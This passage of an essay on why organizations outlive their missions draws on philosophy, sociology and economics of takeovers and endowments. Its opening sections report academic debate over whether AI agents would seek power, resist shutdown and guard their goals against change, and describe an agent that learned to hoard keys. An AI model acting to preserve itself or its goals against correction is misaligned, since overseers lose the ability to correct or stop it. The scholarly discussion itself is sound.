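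He also examines attempts to prove the thesis mathematically, in particular a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In a small example, an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or enter a room where it can settle in either of two states. There are six ways to assign the values 3, 2 and 1 to the three states. Shutting down is best in two of them and entering the room is best in four. The theorem establishes more generally that, under certain conditions, an option that leads to more possible futures is best under at least as many reshufflings of the values as one that leads to fewer. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would also accumulate resources to the detriment of others.

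Thorstad's main objection is that agents act on the values they have, so we can learn little about what they will do by counting the other values they might have had. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If we listed many more crimes he might commit against her, most ways of reassigning his values among the options would favor a crime, but he would be no more likely to commit one. The objection applies to organizations too. Counting possible missions can't show why this charity resists closure, but the four premises concern the mission it actually has.

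He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The theorem's way of counting then implies that most agents should choose Dreamland, although they would be idle there. So the result depends heavily on how one describes being shut down. This matters even more for organizations. A switched-off machine can do nothing more for its goal, but when a charity closes, its forty employees, laboratory equipment and donors' money still exist, and some of them may go on serving the mission elsewhere. How much they would achieve is part of r, and the mathematical model has no direct counterpart for r.

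Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that these theorems assume little about who designed the agents and often concern agents without much moral understanding. Organizations have founders who can write a closing date into the charter, and members who can refuse to do what they think is wrong. Both weaken the inference that an organization will try to survive at all costs because survival is useful.

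Supporters of the thesis reply that designers may fail to give a machine the goal they intended. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to pursue keys for their own sake, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He thinks a capable system with broad training is much less likely to make such a mistake. Something similar may happen to people, even though they understand their organization's mission. After thirty years in which a bigger budget always meant more monitoring, a loyal employee might come to value the budget for its own sake, which would be goal displacement without any gain in pay.

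It is also disputed whether an agent has reason to protect its goals from change. Gallow finds that it does in many simple decisions. In his example, an agent that keeps its desires can later choose whichever of two outcomes it prefers, while an agent that adopts new desires will end up with a fixed outcome. The agent keeps its desires more than half the time. If the values of all the outcomes come from the same distribution, it does so two times in three, because keeping its desires gives it the better of two draws and changing them gives it only one.

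In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. By this reasoning, a board that gives up its work on the parasite on Monday and starts planning a museum on Tuesday makes no mistake about means and ends on either day. When Southan discussed the paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter replied that AI systems may well judge the future by their present values, roughly as humans do, and would then have reason to protect those values.

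The objection seems weaker for organizations than for machines in general. The charity's members want the region to be free of disease next year, whoever is in charge then, and the founders may have written the purpose into the charter so that later boards can't easily change it. Southan grants that an agent might have a reason to keep its goals if it believed acting on new ones would be wrong, but he says defenders of the thesis can't assume this. One can often assume it of a charity, since many of its members joined because they thought it would be wrong to do nothing about the parasite.

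### Serving the staff in order to serve the mission

So far M and S have been separate quantities, but an organization can't produce any mission value without people. Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company, built a theory of organizations on this point in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938). He argued that people contribute to an organization only as long as what it offers them outweighs what they give up. It can offer money, prestige, pleasant colleagues or a share in work they believe in, and the mixture people want varies from person to person and over time.

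Barnard thought an organization must meet two conditions to survive. It must achieve its purpose, which he called effectiveness, and satisfy its members' motives well enough to keep them contributing, which he called efficiency. He observed that most organizations do not meet both conditions and are short-lived.

A director who cares only about the mission will therefore spend a lot on her staff. Suppose a laboratory technician earns $50,000 and could earn $48,000 in an equally pleasant job elsewhere. The $2,000 difference is the technician's staff rent, and the other $48,000 is what it costs to keep her. If the director cuts the technician's pay to $46,000 to buy more test kits, the technician will leave and the kits will sit unused. High salaries, comfortable offices and regular promotions are weak evidence for the staff-interest account unless we know what the same people could get elsewhere.

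The prospect of permanence also encourages staff to stay. If the charity announces that it will close in three years, the employees with the best outside offers will probably leave first, and the remaining work will suffer. A mission-minded director might therefore avoid talking about closure and promise careers that depend on growth. She could instead pay a bonus to everyone who stays until the last day, which would benefit the staff without prolonging the charity's life.

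Barnard doubted that any organization could provide all the inducements its members want, and he expected leaders to make up the difference by persuasion, which changes what people want. A director who can't match commercial salaries may teach her staff to be proud of the charity. This helps her keep good people without raising salaries while the parasite is still a threat. Once the parasite is gone, the charity no longer needs to keep them, but they may still be proud of it and want it to go on.

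## Whether an organization can reach conclusions its members do not hold

Every explanation of survival so far depends on what particular people want or believe. The director cares about the villages, the technician needs her pay, and the staff may stay proud of the charity after the parasite has gone. But an organization might also keep going because of a conclusion that few or none of its members hold. Even a group of three people can reach such a conclusion through a voting rule.

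The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit built a theory of group agents on the possibility that a group can reach conclusions its members do not hold. In *Group Agency* (2011), they count as an agent anything that has beliefs about its surroundings and acts on them to further its goals. A group qualifies if its rules for combining members' opinions reliably give it such beliefs and goals. The theory doesn't require a group to be conscious. As Pettit (2003) grants in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, a group has no perception or memory of its own. It can only use what its members perceive and remember.

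### Three votes and a charter

Suppose the parasite charity has a board of three unpaid members, none of whom has any private stake in the outcome. Its charter tells the board to preserve the charity if and only if the mission is unfinished and no one else would do the work as well. The members judge as follows:

| | Is the mission unfinished? | Would everyone else do the work less well? | Preserve the charity? |
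|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the chair asks only the last question, the board closes the charity by two votes to one. If she holds a vote on each condition and then applies the charter, the board preserves it. No member has reasoned incorrectly, but the three majority opinions contradict one another.

Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. It generalizes a puzzle that the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found in courts. On a panel of three judges, one majority may find that a contract existed and a different majority that the defendant's behavior would have breached it, while only one judge accepts both points and would find the defendant liable.

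With a third condition, the board can reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Suppose the charter also requires that keeping the charity open do the mission more good than harm. A rejects only the first condition, B only the second and C only the third. All three conclude that the charity should close, but each condition passes by two votes to one, so the board keeps the charity open. In Pettit's own example, which has the same structure, three worker-owners decide whether to give up a pay raise for a safety device, and voting on each condition separately commits them to a sacrifice they all oppose.

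The board could instead uphold the vote to close and overrule the vote on one condition, for instance by declaring that the ministry would do the work just as well. But in the two-condition case, two of the three members deny that. Any consistent position the board takes will contradict a majority of its members on at least one question.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when a conclusion requires two conditions, no procedure can meet four requirements at once: accept every consistent combination of opinions, give all members equal weight, settle each question in the same way from the members' answers to that question alone, and always deliver a complete and consistent set of answers. A board that votes on the conditions and infers the conclusion fails the third requirement, because it doesn't use the members' answers to the final question. A board that insists on unanimity fails the fourth,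 because it will often leave questions unsettled.

Real boards seldom vote on their premises one by one, and members often support the same decision for different reasons. Pettit argues that the dilemma still arises over time. He imagines a political party that resolves in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defense. In September it must decide on other spending, and the majority may vote for something inconsistent with the two earlier decisions taken together.

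Similarly, the charity's board might state in a March grant application that the mission is unfinished, then decline a merger in June because the ministry couldn't do the work as well as the charity does. When someone proposes closure in September, the minutes already contain the whole case against it. Different majorities may have passed the two resolutions, and perhaps nobody was thinking about closure either time.

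Pettit expects groups to stand by most of their earlier commitments, because a group that kept dropping them would lose its members' loyalty and outsiders' respect. That is plausible for a charity that needs donors every year. It is less convincing when a board is deciding whether to close the charity, because a board can change its mind once without becoming known for it, and a closed charity no longer needs grants.

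### What the dilemma can explain

Pettit uses the dilemma against the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who held that ascribing a belief to a group is only an indirect way of ascribing it to all or most of its members. Suppose two new people replace B and C, and both reject both conditions. The members still favor closing by two to one, and the charter hasn't changed, but now both conditions fail and the charity closes. So the board's conclusion about survival depends on the procedure and the members' opinions on all the questions, not just their opinions about survival.

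Someone who believes that only individuals reason can accept all of this, since the members did the thinking and the chair applied the charter's rule. Nobody pressured the board to keep the charity open, but a researcher who interviewed the original board and found a majority for closing might suspect that the staff had. The charter's rule is about the mission, so this is a version of the mission-based account of why organizations survive, in which the group, rather than most of its members, draws the conclusion.

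The example shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show that boards lean towards survival. Under this charter the mismatch can only favour survival, because any majority for preserving the charity consists of people who accept both conditions, so both conditions pass too. Under a different charter, the mismatch can favour closure. Suppose the board must preserve the charity if either the parasite may return or another disease requires the laboratory. A accepts only the first reason, B only the second and C neither. Two of the three would keep the charity, but each reason fails by two votes to one, so the board would close it if it voted on the reasons separately.

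How often a mismatch occurs depends on how opinions are spread. Suppose each member accepts each of the original two conditions independently with probability p. A mismatch among three members requires one to accept both conditions, another only the first and the third only the second. These positions can be assigned in six ways, so the probability is 6p⁴(1 − p)². That is about 9 per cent if p is a half, and it peaks at about 13 per cent if p is two thirds. In an assembly of 101 people with p at 0.6, it is about 96 per cent, because a majority almost always accepts each condition while only 36 per cent of members, on average, accept both. But members of real boards talk to each other and tend to agree or disagree on both conditions together, which makes mismatches rarer.

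Members who care about the result can also prevent it by answering dishonestly. B wants the charity closed. If she knows how A and C will vote, she can say the mission is finished, although she believes it isn't. The first condition for keeping the charity open then fails, and it closes. The board's conclusion differs from the majority's only if members answer the questions honestly or don't foresee what decision their answers will produce.

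There is little evidence from real groups. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports what it calls a first empirical test and finds "no discontinuity between group and member attitudes". It concludes that the dilemma is about the design of institutions and doesn't establish that groups have minds. The logic of the board example still holds, but this finding is a reason not to assume that such cases are common. The logic requires only voters and a rule, so it would apply equally to a panel of AI agents. Groups of such agents can also behave differently from single ones.

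### Organizational needs and members' motives

Sociologists have made a stronger claim, that organizations tend to maintain themselves regardless of what their members say or what is written in their charters. The American sociologist Philip Selznick set out an early version in *An Approach to a Theory of Bureaucracy* (1943). He argued that people who want something done together have to delegate the work to officials. Running the organization then creates new problems, such as paying staff, keeping order and settling disputes, which may have little to do with the original goal. As these problems take up more of the officials' time and thought, they replace the goal in practice. The charity's director might spend a month on the payroll, the laboratory's lease and a quarrel between two managers without asking whether the villages still need her.

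In 1948 Selznick argued that an organization itself has needs, including security against outside forces, stable lines of authority and communication, stable informal relations, continuity of policy and a shared outlook. His main case was the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency that built dams and promoted development. It gained the support of local agricultural institutions by bringing them into its decision-making, but they then shifted its farming and land policies towards their own interests. Selznick called this co-optation and saw it as a way to avert threats to an organization's stability or existence. According to *Organizational Actors, Character, and Selznick's Theory of Organizations* (2015), he thought that commitments like the Authority's to these institutions give an organization a character, which guides its leaders' later decisions.

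The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann reached a related conclusion by asking why members do what an organization requires. *Membership and Motives in Social Systems* (Luhmann, 2019), a posthumous edition, gives membership as the classical answer. People join freely and accept what Chester Barnard called a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they will follow without needing to agree with each one. The *Translators' Introduction* to an English collection of Luhmann's essays illustrates the idea with the mail, which arrives because rules tie the mailman's wages to his duties, not because he is benevolent.

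A member's motive for taking part can therefore be separate from the organization's purpose. The sociologist Kühl (2010) argues in *Mitgliedschaft* that because paid members will comply with almost any purpose, an organization can change its purpose without first asking them, and can preserve itself by adapting as its surroundings change. He gives the example of the Spanish writer Jorge Semprún, who worked underground for the Communist Party under Franco and later became a minister. At a state ceremony, a policeman told Semprún that he had once been among those hunting him. The policeman had kept his job even though the police now had new superiors and a new purpose.

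Kühl (2010), in *Zwecke*, compares purposes to blinkers that narrow an organization's view to a few aims, and says the organization can exchange them. Nokia, for example, once made rubber boots and later made mobile phones. Kühl adds that an organization isn't entirely free to switch, because its machines and its employees' training may be of little use for anything else.

In the staff-interest account, employees fight for the organization because it pays them. For Luhmann, pay makes them willing to go along with whatever it decides, including a decision to close. The two ideas are compatible, because employees who don't mind whether they test for parasites or sell museum tickets may still care very much about keeping their jobs, and they won't resist goal displacement that saves those jobs.

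### Elster's demand for a mechanism

In *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory* (1982), the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster objected to explaining a practice merely by its benefit to a system. He argued that an unintended benefit explains a practice only if the benefit keeps the practice going through a causal loop. He complained that social scientists usually demonstrate the benefit but assume the loop.

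The objection is a serious problem for Selznick's "needs". If the Tennessee Valley Authority's leaders brought in local institutions to win their support, that intention explains the decision, and the organization's need for security adds nothing to the explanation. If the leaders had no such intention, Selznick has to explain what made them act as though they did. His 1943 argument holds up better because it names a cause, the daily problems that take up officials' attention.

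The philosopher G. A. Cohen replied to Elster that there can be good evidence that something exists because of its benefits before anyone knows how those benefits bring it about. Naturalists before Darwin had such evidence about the organs of animals. This defense requires that a practice reliably appear whenever it would be beneficial. For organizations, that would be hard to establish by studying only the survivors, because selection removes organizations whose practices did not work.

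Both sociologists could meet Elster's demand by pointing to ordinary rules and routines. For Luhmann's theory, the most natural example is budgeting. An organization that keeps its members by paying them has to keep finding money, as Kühl points out, and it will usually have people and procedures for this. Suppose the charity's finance rules start from last year's budget and add 3 per cent in real terms unless the board objects. After ten years the budget is 34 per cent larger, although nobody may have decided that the charity should grow.

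Selznick's argument suggests planning routines as one mechanism. A three-year plan asks each manager for targets and staffing needs, but the form has no place to recommend closing the laboratory. The laboratory then signs a five-year lease based on the plan, and when closure does come up, the cost of breaking the lease counts against it. This is the loop Elster asked for, because the plan produces commitments that give the board a reason to approve another plan.

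Rules for dissolution can favor survival even more directly. Suppose a larger board has nine trustees, and the charter requires a two-thirds majority to close the charity but only a simple majority to pass a budget. If five trustees want to close and four don't, the motion fails by one vote and the charity stays open, even though most of its trustees want to close it. Unlike the discursive dilemma, which can favor either outcome, this rule always favors survival. The founders may have had a good reason for it, such as protecting a long-term mission from a brief change of opinion.

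Directors' legal duties are also a mechanism, but they don't always favor survival. British company law requires directors to promote the success of the company, with regard to the long term. It can also make them personally liable for creditors' losses if they keep trading once insolvent liquidation has become unavoidable. In England and Wales, when a charity has fulfilled its purposes as far as possible, its trustees have a duty to take steps so that its property can serve other suitable charitable purposes, which protects the use of the money but not the organization itself.

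Such mechanisms can be tested by changing a rule while the people stay the same. If a charity continues while its charter renews it by default, but closes once the charter is amended to close it by default, then the old rule was keeping it open. Staff self-interest may still explain why the rule exists. Employees who want to keep their jobs have reason to draft a planning form with no option to close, and that form can remain in use after they leave.

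### Loyalty without income

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon described a motive that lies between staff self-interest and the needs of the mission. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he wrote that a person identifies with a group when she judges her options by their consequences for that group. He distinguished loyalty to an organization's objectives from loyalty to the organization itself. Someone loyal to the objectives will resist changes to them and may leave if they change too much, while someone loyal to the organization will support changes in its objectives that help it survive and grow.

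Neither kind of loyalty needs a salary to sustain it, but they lead to different behavior, and only one of them behaves like devotion to the mission:

| What members value | They are offered equally good jobs elsewhere | A better successor appears and hires none of them | A donor will pay only for a museum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their pay and careers | They stop resisting closure | They resist | They accept |
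| The mission | They resist as before | They hand over the work | They refuse |
| The charity itself | They resist as before | They resist | They accept |

The job offer alone would therefore mislead a researcher, because members who still resist after it may be devoted to the villages or only to the charity. A researcher would need the successor or the museum to tell which. Kühl reports Luhmann's argument that an organization loses flexibility when its members identify with its purpose. For example, a mason who saw himself as the builder of one particular cathedral would have been hard to move to another site.

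People disagree about which account loyalty to the organization supports. It counts against the usual staff-interest account, since the loyal member gains no pay or promotion by it. A defender of that account can answer that pride and belonging are gains too, and should be counted in the member's staff rent. But then a director who gives up her post for the good of the villages is also pursuing her own satisfaction, and it is hard to think of any behavior that would count against the account.

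This loyalty isn't straightforward evidence for the mission-based account either. Even if a director encouraged the loyalty for the sake of the mission, members who value the charity for itself will defend it when the mission no longer requires it.

Simon's explanation of why members identify with their organization does not settle whether their loyalty comes from self-interest. One source of identification is a personal stake in the organization's success, through pay and promotion. If that is the main source, self-interest underlies the loyalty, even in members who have long stopped thinking about money. Another source is attention, since people give most weight to the considerations that their work puts in front of them.

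DeWitt Dearborn and Simon looked for the effect of attention in *Selective Perception* (1958). They gave 23 executives of one company the same description of a steel firm and asked what problem its new president should tackle first. Five of the six sales executives mentioned sales, compared with five of the other seventeen. The executives were reading about someone else's company, so none of them could gain from their answer. However, the study is small, and people who already notice sales problems may be the ones who go into sales. It also doesn't show that people who notice an organization's problems want it to survive.

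## Firms and endowments: what happens when a leader's private stake changes

A chief executive who will retire next year loses little pay if another company buys her firm, while one who is fifty may lose fifteen years of it. The executive's age doesn't change the firm's business, so if firms are sold more often when their chief executives are close to retirement, the leader's private stake is probably part of the reason. Economists have looked for patterns like this in takeovers, executive pay and university endowments.

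A takeover doesn't usually close a firm. The factories carry on under a new owner, much as the charity's monitoring would if the health ministry absorbed it, but the firm loses its independence and its chief executive usually loses her job. People disagree about what a company is for, but most research on takeovers treats its purpose as earning a return for shareholders, and by that measure a buyer is often a better successor. *CEO Preferences and Acquisitions* (Jenter and Lewellen, 2015) reports that shareholders of the American public firms acquired between 1990 and 2012 received a median of 36 per cent more than the earlier share price. If that earlier price fairly measured the firm's value on its own, buyers typically thought r, the share of that value others would deliver, was at least 1.36. But a buyer may have paid too much, or have paid to get rid of a competitor.

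### Takeovers when the chief executive is about to retire

Jenter and Lewellen studied US public firms from 1989 to 2007. They took 65 as the usual retirement age because an unusually large share of people retire then, more than pension and health insurance rules can explain. A firm whose chief executive was just below retirement age had about a 4.4 per cent chance each year of receiving a successful takeover bid. The chance was 5.8 per cent, about a third higher, for a firm whose chief executive was between 64 and 66. These figures allow for other differences between the firms and their chief executives, and for a merger wave between 1997 and 1999.

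Takeovers rose only slightly as chief executives approached retirement age and then jumped. The jump remained when Jenter and Lewellen allowed for a general effect of age. Older chief executives may run older firms, which buyers may find more attractive, but that should raise takeovers gradually, since few things about a firm's business are likely to change abruptly when its chief executive turns 64.

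Succession is one possible exception. A board that has to replace its chief executive anyway might prefer to sell the firm for the firm's own reasons, not the executive's private ones. Jenter and Lewellen found no larger effect in the firms and industries where they expected successors to be hardest to find. They also found little sign that retiring chief executives were selling to cash in their shares, or that buyers were using these takeovers to remove bad managers. These checks depend on the quality of their measures, and outsiders can't easily measure how hard it would be for a firm to replace its leader.

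The effect of retirement age also depended on how well a firm's owners could control its chief executive. Jenter and Lewellen combined six measures of this control, including the board's size and independence and how much stock the directors held. When this index rose by one standard deviation, roughly the typical gap between a firm and the average, the effect fell from 2.4 to 0.7 percentage points a year. Better-governed firms with young chief executives were also acquired more often. A private stake seems to matter most where its holder has the power to act on it, as the example of the director with a $200,000 staff rent would suggest.

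During the merger wave of the late 1990s, the peak in takeovers moved to firms whose chief executives were slightly younger than 64. Jenter and Lewellen suggest that the rewards for selling had grown large enough to make up for losing a few more years in the job. If so, these chief executives were weighing what they would personally lose from a sale against what they would gain, and had no fixed attachment to the firm's independence.

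It is less clear whether the chief executives who sold or those who refused were acting in the shareholders' interest. Jenter and Lewellen found that premiums were no lower when the chief executive was at retirement age, and they infer that younger chief executives had been refusing deals that would have benefited shareholders. Other research has found lower premiums for firms with retirement-age chief executives, which would mean that some of the extra sales were priced too low, perhaps because the chief executive had nothing to lose. Either way, the leader's stake changed how often firms lost their independence.

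### Paying the chief executive to let go

If a chief executive resists a sale because of what she would lose, a buyer should be able to weaken her resistance by compensating her. In *What's In It For Me?*, Hartzell, Ofek and Yermack (2002) examined what chief executives received in 311 American mergers announced between 1995 and 1997. Nearly all the deals were friendly, and less than 3 per cent began with an unsolicited bid. The typical chief executive was 54 and earned about $521,000 a year in salary and bonus.

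The median chief executive gained between $4 million and $5 million from the merger. Much of this came from shares and options, which rose in value for other shareholders too. About 69 per cent also had a "golden parachute", a payment promised in advance in case the firm changed hands. Hartzell and colleagues were most interested in the cash that some chief executives negotiated during the merger itself. In 12 per cent of cases the board increased the parachute, by an average of about $3.25 million. In 27 per cent the chief executive received a special payment averaging about $4.4 million, usually labelled as a consulting contract or an agreement not to compete.

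Chief executives who became officers of the buying company received about $4.7 million less of this negotiated cash than those who did not. The typical chief executive would earn about $5.7 million in salary and bonus from age 54 to 65, or somewhat less in present value. So the $4.7 million difference is close to what she would lose if she never worked again, and most of those who left did not find another job.

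Hartzell and colleagues also came close to measuring staff rent. They estimated what each chief executive would normally earn, given the firm's industry, size and share performance, and treated any pay above that as a rent she would lose in the sale. For each dollar of annual overpayment, she received three to four more dollars in negotiated cash. This is about half what one would expect if she could have counted on being overpaid until retirement, but she probably couldn't. Among the chief executives who stayed on after the merger, the overpaid ones received an average raise of 3 per cent the next year, compared with 43 per cent for the underpaid.

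These payments needn't have harmed the owners. The median target was worth $386 million and the median premium was about 30 per cent, or roughly $117 million for a firm of that size, so $5 million would be a small price for removing an obstacle to the sale. But Hartzell and colleagues found that shareholders tended to receive lower premiums when the chief executive got a special bonus or a post with the buyer. Other researchers find no reduction in premiums when the buyer keeps the chief executive on, and think buyers keep those whose skills they need.

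For the question of survival, the study's main weakness is that all 311 mergers went through. Hartzell and colleagues cite press reports of deals that collapsed because executives couldn't agree on who would hold which post, but they didn't compare completed deals with failed ones, so we can't tell how many of the sales would have happened without the payments. The study also had no good measure of a manager's ability. A weak chief executive is less likely to get a post with the buyer and less able to bargain for cash, so the true trade-off between a job and a payment may be larger than $4.7 million.

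### Executive pay and the size of the firm

Niskanen assumed that an official's salary and standing rise with her budget. In companies, the link between executive pay and firm size is well established. In a survey of research on pay, George Baker, Michael Jensen and Kevin Murphy (1988) reported that a firm 10 per cent larger typically pays its executives about 3 per cent more. At that rate, the chief executive of a firm twice as large would earn about 23 per cent more.

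But that comparison is between different people at different firms, so it doesn't show that a chief executive who doubles her own firm will get the raise. Bebchuk and Grinstein (2005), in *Firm Expansion and CEO Pay*, looked instead at what chief executives earned after they had decided to expand. Allowing for the firm's performance and other characteristics, they found that those who had expanded more were paid more, by an amount large enough to matter economically. The pattern remained when they left out firms that had made big acquisitions, so it can't be explained entirely by the rewards boards often give chief executives for completing such deals.

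This shows that a chief executive who cares about pay has a reason to expand, but not that she expands for that reason. A board may give a capable chief executive both more money to invest and a higher salary. Larger firms may also be harder to run, or may gain more from a talented manager, and so would have to pay more to attract one. The market value of the manager's skill would then have risen along with her pay, and her staff rent might not have changed. Studies of retirement are more informative because the date a chief executive turns 65 doesn't depend on the firm's prospects or the board's opinion of her.

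Executives can also earn more without their firms growing. In *The Growth of Executive Pay* (2005), the same two economists found that American executive pay rose between 1993 and 2003 by much more than changes in firm size could explain, so an executive could have done well in those years at a firm that stayed the same size.

### What managers do when a takeover is less likely

If managers generally want larger firms, they should expand more when owners have less control. In the 1980s, many American states passed laws meant to make hostile takeovers harder. In *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (2003), Bertrand and Mullainathan used these laws to study what managers do with more freedom.

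Each law covers firms incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories are. Two factories in Ohio may therefore face the same local economy while a new Delaware law protects only one of their parent firms. Researchers can compare such factories to separate the effect of the law from that of a local boom or recession, which might have led a state to pass the law.

*Enjoying the Quiet Life?* reports that wages rose at protected firms, particularly for white-collar workers. The firms closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and both productivity and profitability fell. Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that managers may prefer a quiet life to building an empire. Such a manager would close fewer plants to avoid fights with workers, and open fewer to avoid months of planning and the risk of failure.

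In Downs's terms, these managers behaved more like conservers than climbers. Old plants stayed open while profitability fell, which supports the staff-interest account of survival. But the result counts against the idea that self-interest generally makes organizations grow. It also fits Wyckoff's prediction that officials in rich countries will choose slack over a larger budget. Higher wages are not always slack, since they may keep good workers or get more effort from them, but then we would expect productivity to rise.

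Gormley and Matsa (2016), in *Playing it safe?*, used the same kind of law and found that protected managers expanded by buying firms in other lines of business, which made their own firms less likely to get into financial trouble. Such acquisitions rose by more than a quarter relative to unaffected firms in the same state and industry, according to the 2014 draft, or by about a third, according to another version of the abstract. The managers tended to buy "cash cows", businesses that reliably bring in more money than they need. Their firms also held more cash, and their share prices became less volatile.

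Shareholders don't need a manager to reduce their risk for them. Someone who owns part of a steel firm can buy shares in a food company. The steel firm's chief executive can't spread her career over two firms in the same way, so she gains much more than the shareholders do if her firm buys the food company. Share prices fell when firms announced these acquisitions, which suggests that investors expected to lose money on them. The acquisitions were more common at firms in greater danger of distress, firms where insiders owned more of the stock, and firms with younger chief executives, who have more years of pay ahead of them. Jenter and Lewellen similarly found that chief executives with few working years left resisted takeovers less.

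So the firms apparently grew in order to survive. Their managers seem to have wanted what Downs's conservers want, although an observer who saw only the acquisitions would probably take them for empire builders. The two studies of protected managers are compatible, because a manager can avoid the work of opening a plant and still buy a dull, profitable company that makes her job safer.

Both studies assume that the laws protected managers, which other economists dispute. Matthew Cain, Stephen McKeon and Steven Solomon (2017), in *Do Takeover Laws Matter?*, examined five decades of hostile takeovers and found that laws of this type, which make a hostile buyer wait before it can merge with its target, had no discernible effect on how many takeovers occurred. Jonathan Karpoff and Michael Wittry (2018), in *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments*, argued that the effect of such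 a law depends on court decisions, the state's other laws and the defenses a firm already has. When they took these into account, the conclusions of nine earlier studies changed substantially. Managers may have felt safer even if the laws did not protect them, but the evidence that protected managers prefer a quiet life is weaker than a comparison of neighboring factories suggests.

### University presidents and the size of the endowment

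Universities have no shareholders and nobody can buy them, but many hold an endowment, a fund of invested gifts that pays for part of their work. Most have a rule for how much to spend from it each year. Suppose a university spends 5 per cent of the fund's average value over the past three years. If the fund was worth $1 billion for two years and then fell to $800 million, the rule allows about $46.7 million, down from $50 million. Because of the averaging, spending falls by a smaller percentage than the fund. A university that regards its endowment as insurance might spend more than the rule allows in a bad year, because that is when it needs the money most.

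Brown, Dimmock and colleagues (2014), in *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks*, found that after endowment losses, American doctoral universities withdrew less than their own rules allowed, but after gains they didn't withdraw more than the rules allowed. The researchers call this "endowment hoarding". For example, a university might spend $43 million when its rule permits $46.7 million. They also found that endowment losses led to staff cuts.

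The hoarding after a loss was strongest where the fund was close to its value when the current president took office. A university might have good reason to be careful after a loss, since it has to think of future students as well as present ones, but that doesn't explain this pattern. Suppose two universities each have a fund now worth $800 million and differ only in what the fund was worth when their presidents took office, which was $800 million at the first and $500 million at the second. Future students have the same claim on both funds, yet the first president is more likely to hold money back. The most natural explanation is that she doesn't want people to say the endowment shrank while she was in charge.

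A university president's stake in the endowment is therefore mainly her reputation, though a good record may also help her find a better job. The staff as a whole don't share that stake. If a university spends less than its spending rule allows while it is cutting jobs, employees bear some of the burden of keeping the endowment intact. The president's own interest explains this much more easily than the sum of what every member of the organization stands to lose.

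The comparison isn't an experiment, because universities don't appoint presidents at random. Trustees may also use the endowment's value at the president's arrival as a benchmark, in which case the caution is as much theirs as hers. Legal limits could also explain the caution, since many states used to restrict spending from a gift whose value had fallen below the original amount. If markets fell soon after a president arrived, many recent gifts would drop below their original amounts at the same time as the whole endowment dropped below its starting value. A careful test would have to separate the effect of the legal limits from the effect of the benchmark.

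Some nonprofit organizations hold far larger reserves than one would expect. Core, Guay and Verdi (2006), in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms*, attribute these excess endowments to agency problems, which arise when managers serve interests other than those of the people who fund them. Most of the excess endowments persisted over time, and the organizations with persistent ones did not increase their program spending or investment faster than others, which suggests they were not saving to expand. The evidence also went against the possibility that donors watch these organizations closely enough to trust them with the money.

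In the parasite charity, this would be a reserve large enough to cover twenty bad years when the board can reasonably expect two. The excess protects the charity against almost anything, including the loss of donors who decide it is no longer needed.

The finding has held up only in part. Calabrese and Gupta (2019), in *A Replication of "Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms"*, confirmed that excess endowments were unrelated to growth in program spending, but found that persistent ones were associated with growth in fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment. Some of these organizations may therefore have been saving for a building, which may or may not have served the mission. A charity might build a new laboratory because it needs one to detect outbreaks or because its director wants a nicer one.

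Core and colleagues also compared different organizations rather than following a change in one leader's stake, so their evidence bears less directly on motive than the pattern around a president's starting value. Still, some people who run endowments have a financial interest in their size. *Paying Managers of Complex Portfolios*, a more recent study of university and other endowments, found that chief investment officers earn significantly more when the fund is larger, and that the difference is greatest in their bonuses. Here too there is an innocent explanation. A larger fund may be harder to manage, and the people who can manage it may have better offers elsewhere.

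### How far evidence of this kind can go

Jenter and Lewellen's comparison is the strongest of these because the leader's stake changes at a time that has little to do with the firm's prospects. It is good evidence that private stakes affect whether organizations stay independent, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if nobody had a stake.

Suppose that a chief executive with ten years left would refuse 60 of every 100 good offers to buy her firm, and that one about to retire would refuse 45. The difference of 15 is the effect of those ten years. The retiring chief executive could have several reasons for the other 45 refusals. She may think the buyer would ruin the business, or she may have spent thirty years at the firm and want it to outlive her. She may want to protect her colleagues, who would still have something to lose from a sale. Or she may enjoy being the head of an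 independent company until her last day, which is a private stake that her age hasn't removed. So we can't tell from either number whether the mission would keep the organization going.

We can't infer even this much from the actual figures, because Jenter and Lewellen counted sales, not refusals. About 94 in 100 firms with chief executives of retirement age went through the year without a successful bid. Most of them may never have had an offer worth considering, so their continued independence is not evidence that anyone resisted.

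The measured effect can also understate the motive, because a private stake changes the outcome only when the decision is otherwise close. The charity's staff rent of 20, for example, changed the board's decision only when r was between 1 and 1.2, although the employees wanted to keep their jobs just as much at other values. If few firms are near the point where a sale becomes worthwhile, even a strong and nearly universal wish to keep one's job will have little effect on the number of takeovers.

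## Government agencies and charities: salaries, budget requests and fundraising

Larger companies pay their chief executives more, and Niskanen assumed that officials also gain when their agency grows. Pay is the easiest gain to check because governments keep records of it.

### Whether officials earn more when their agency grows

The economists Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap tested whether American federal employees' pay had risen faster in agencies that had grown. *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat* (1989) used a random sample of white-collar staff and found no significant link. *Explaining the Success of Federal Employees as an Interest Group* (1994) gives more detail. The sample covered 15,000 employees in 45 agencies in 1980 and 1985, and only one of many tests showed a significant effect. By that estimate, doubling an agency's size would raise salaries by 4.4 per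 cent compared with an agency that didn't grow, or $2,200 a year for an official on $50,000. This effect was no longer significant when Johnson and Libecap left out the Department of Defense.

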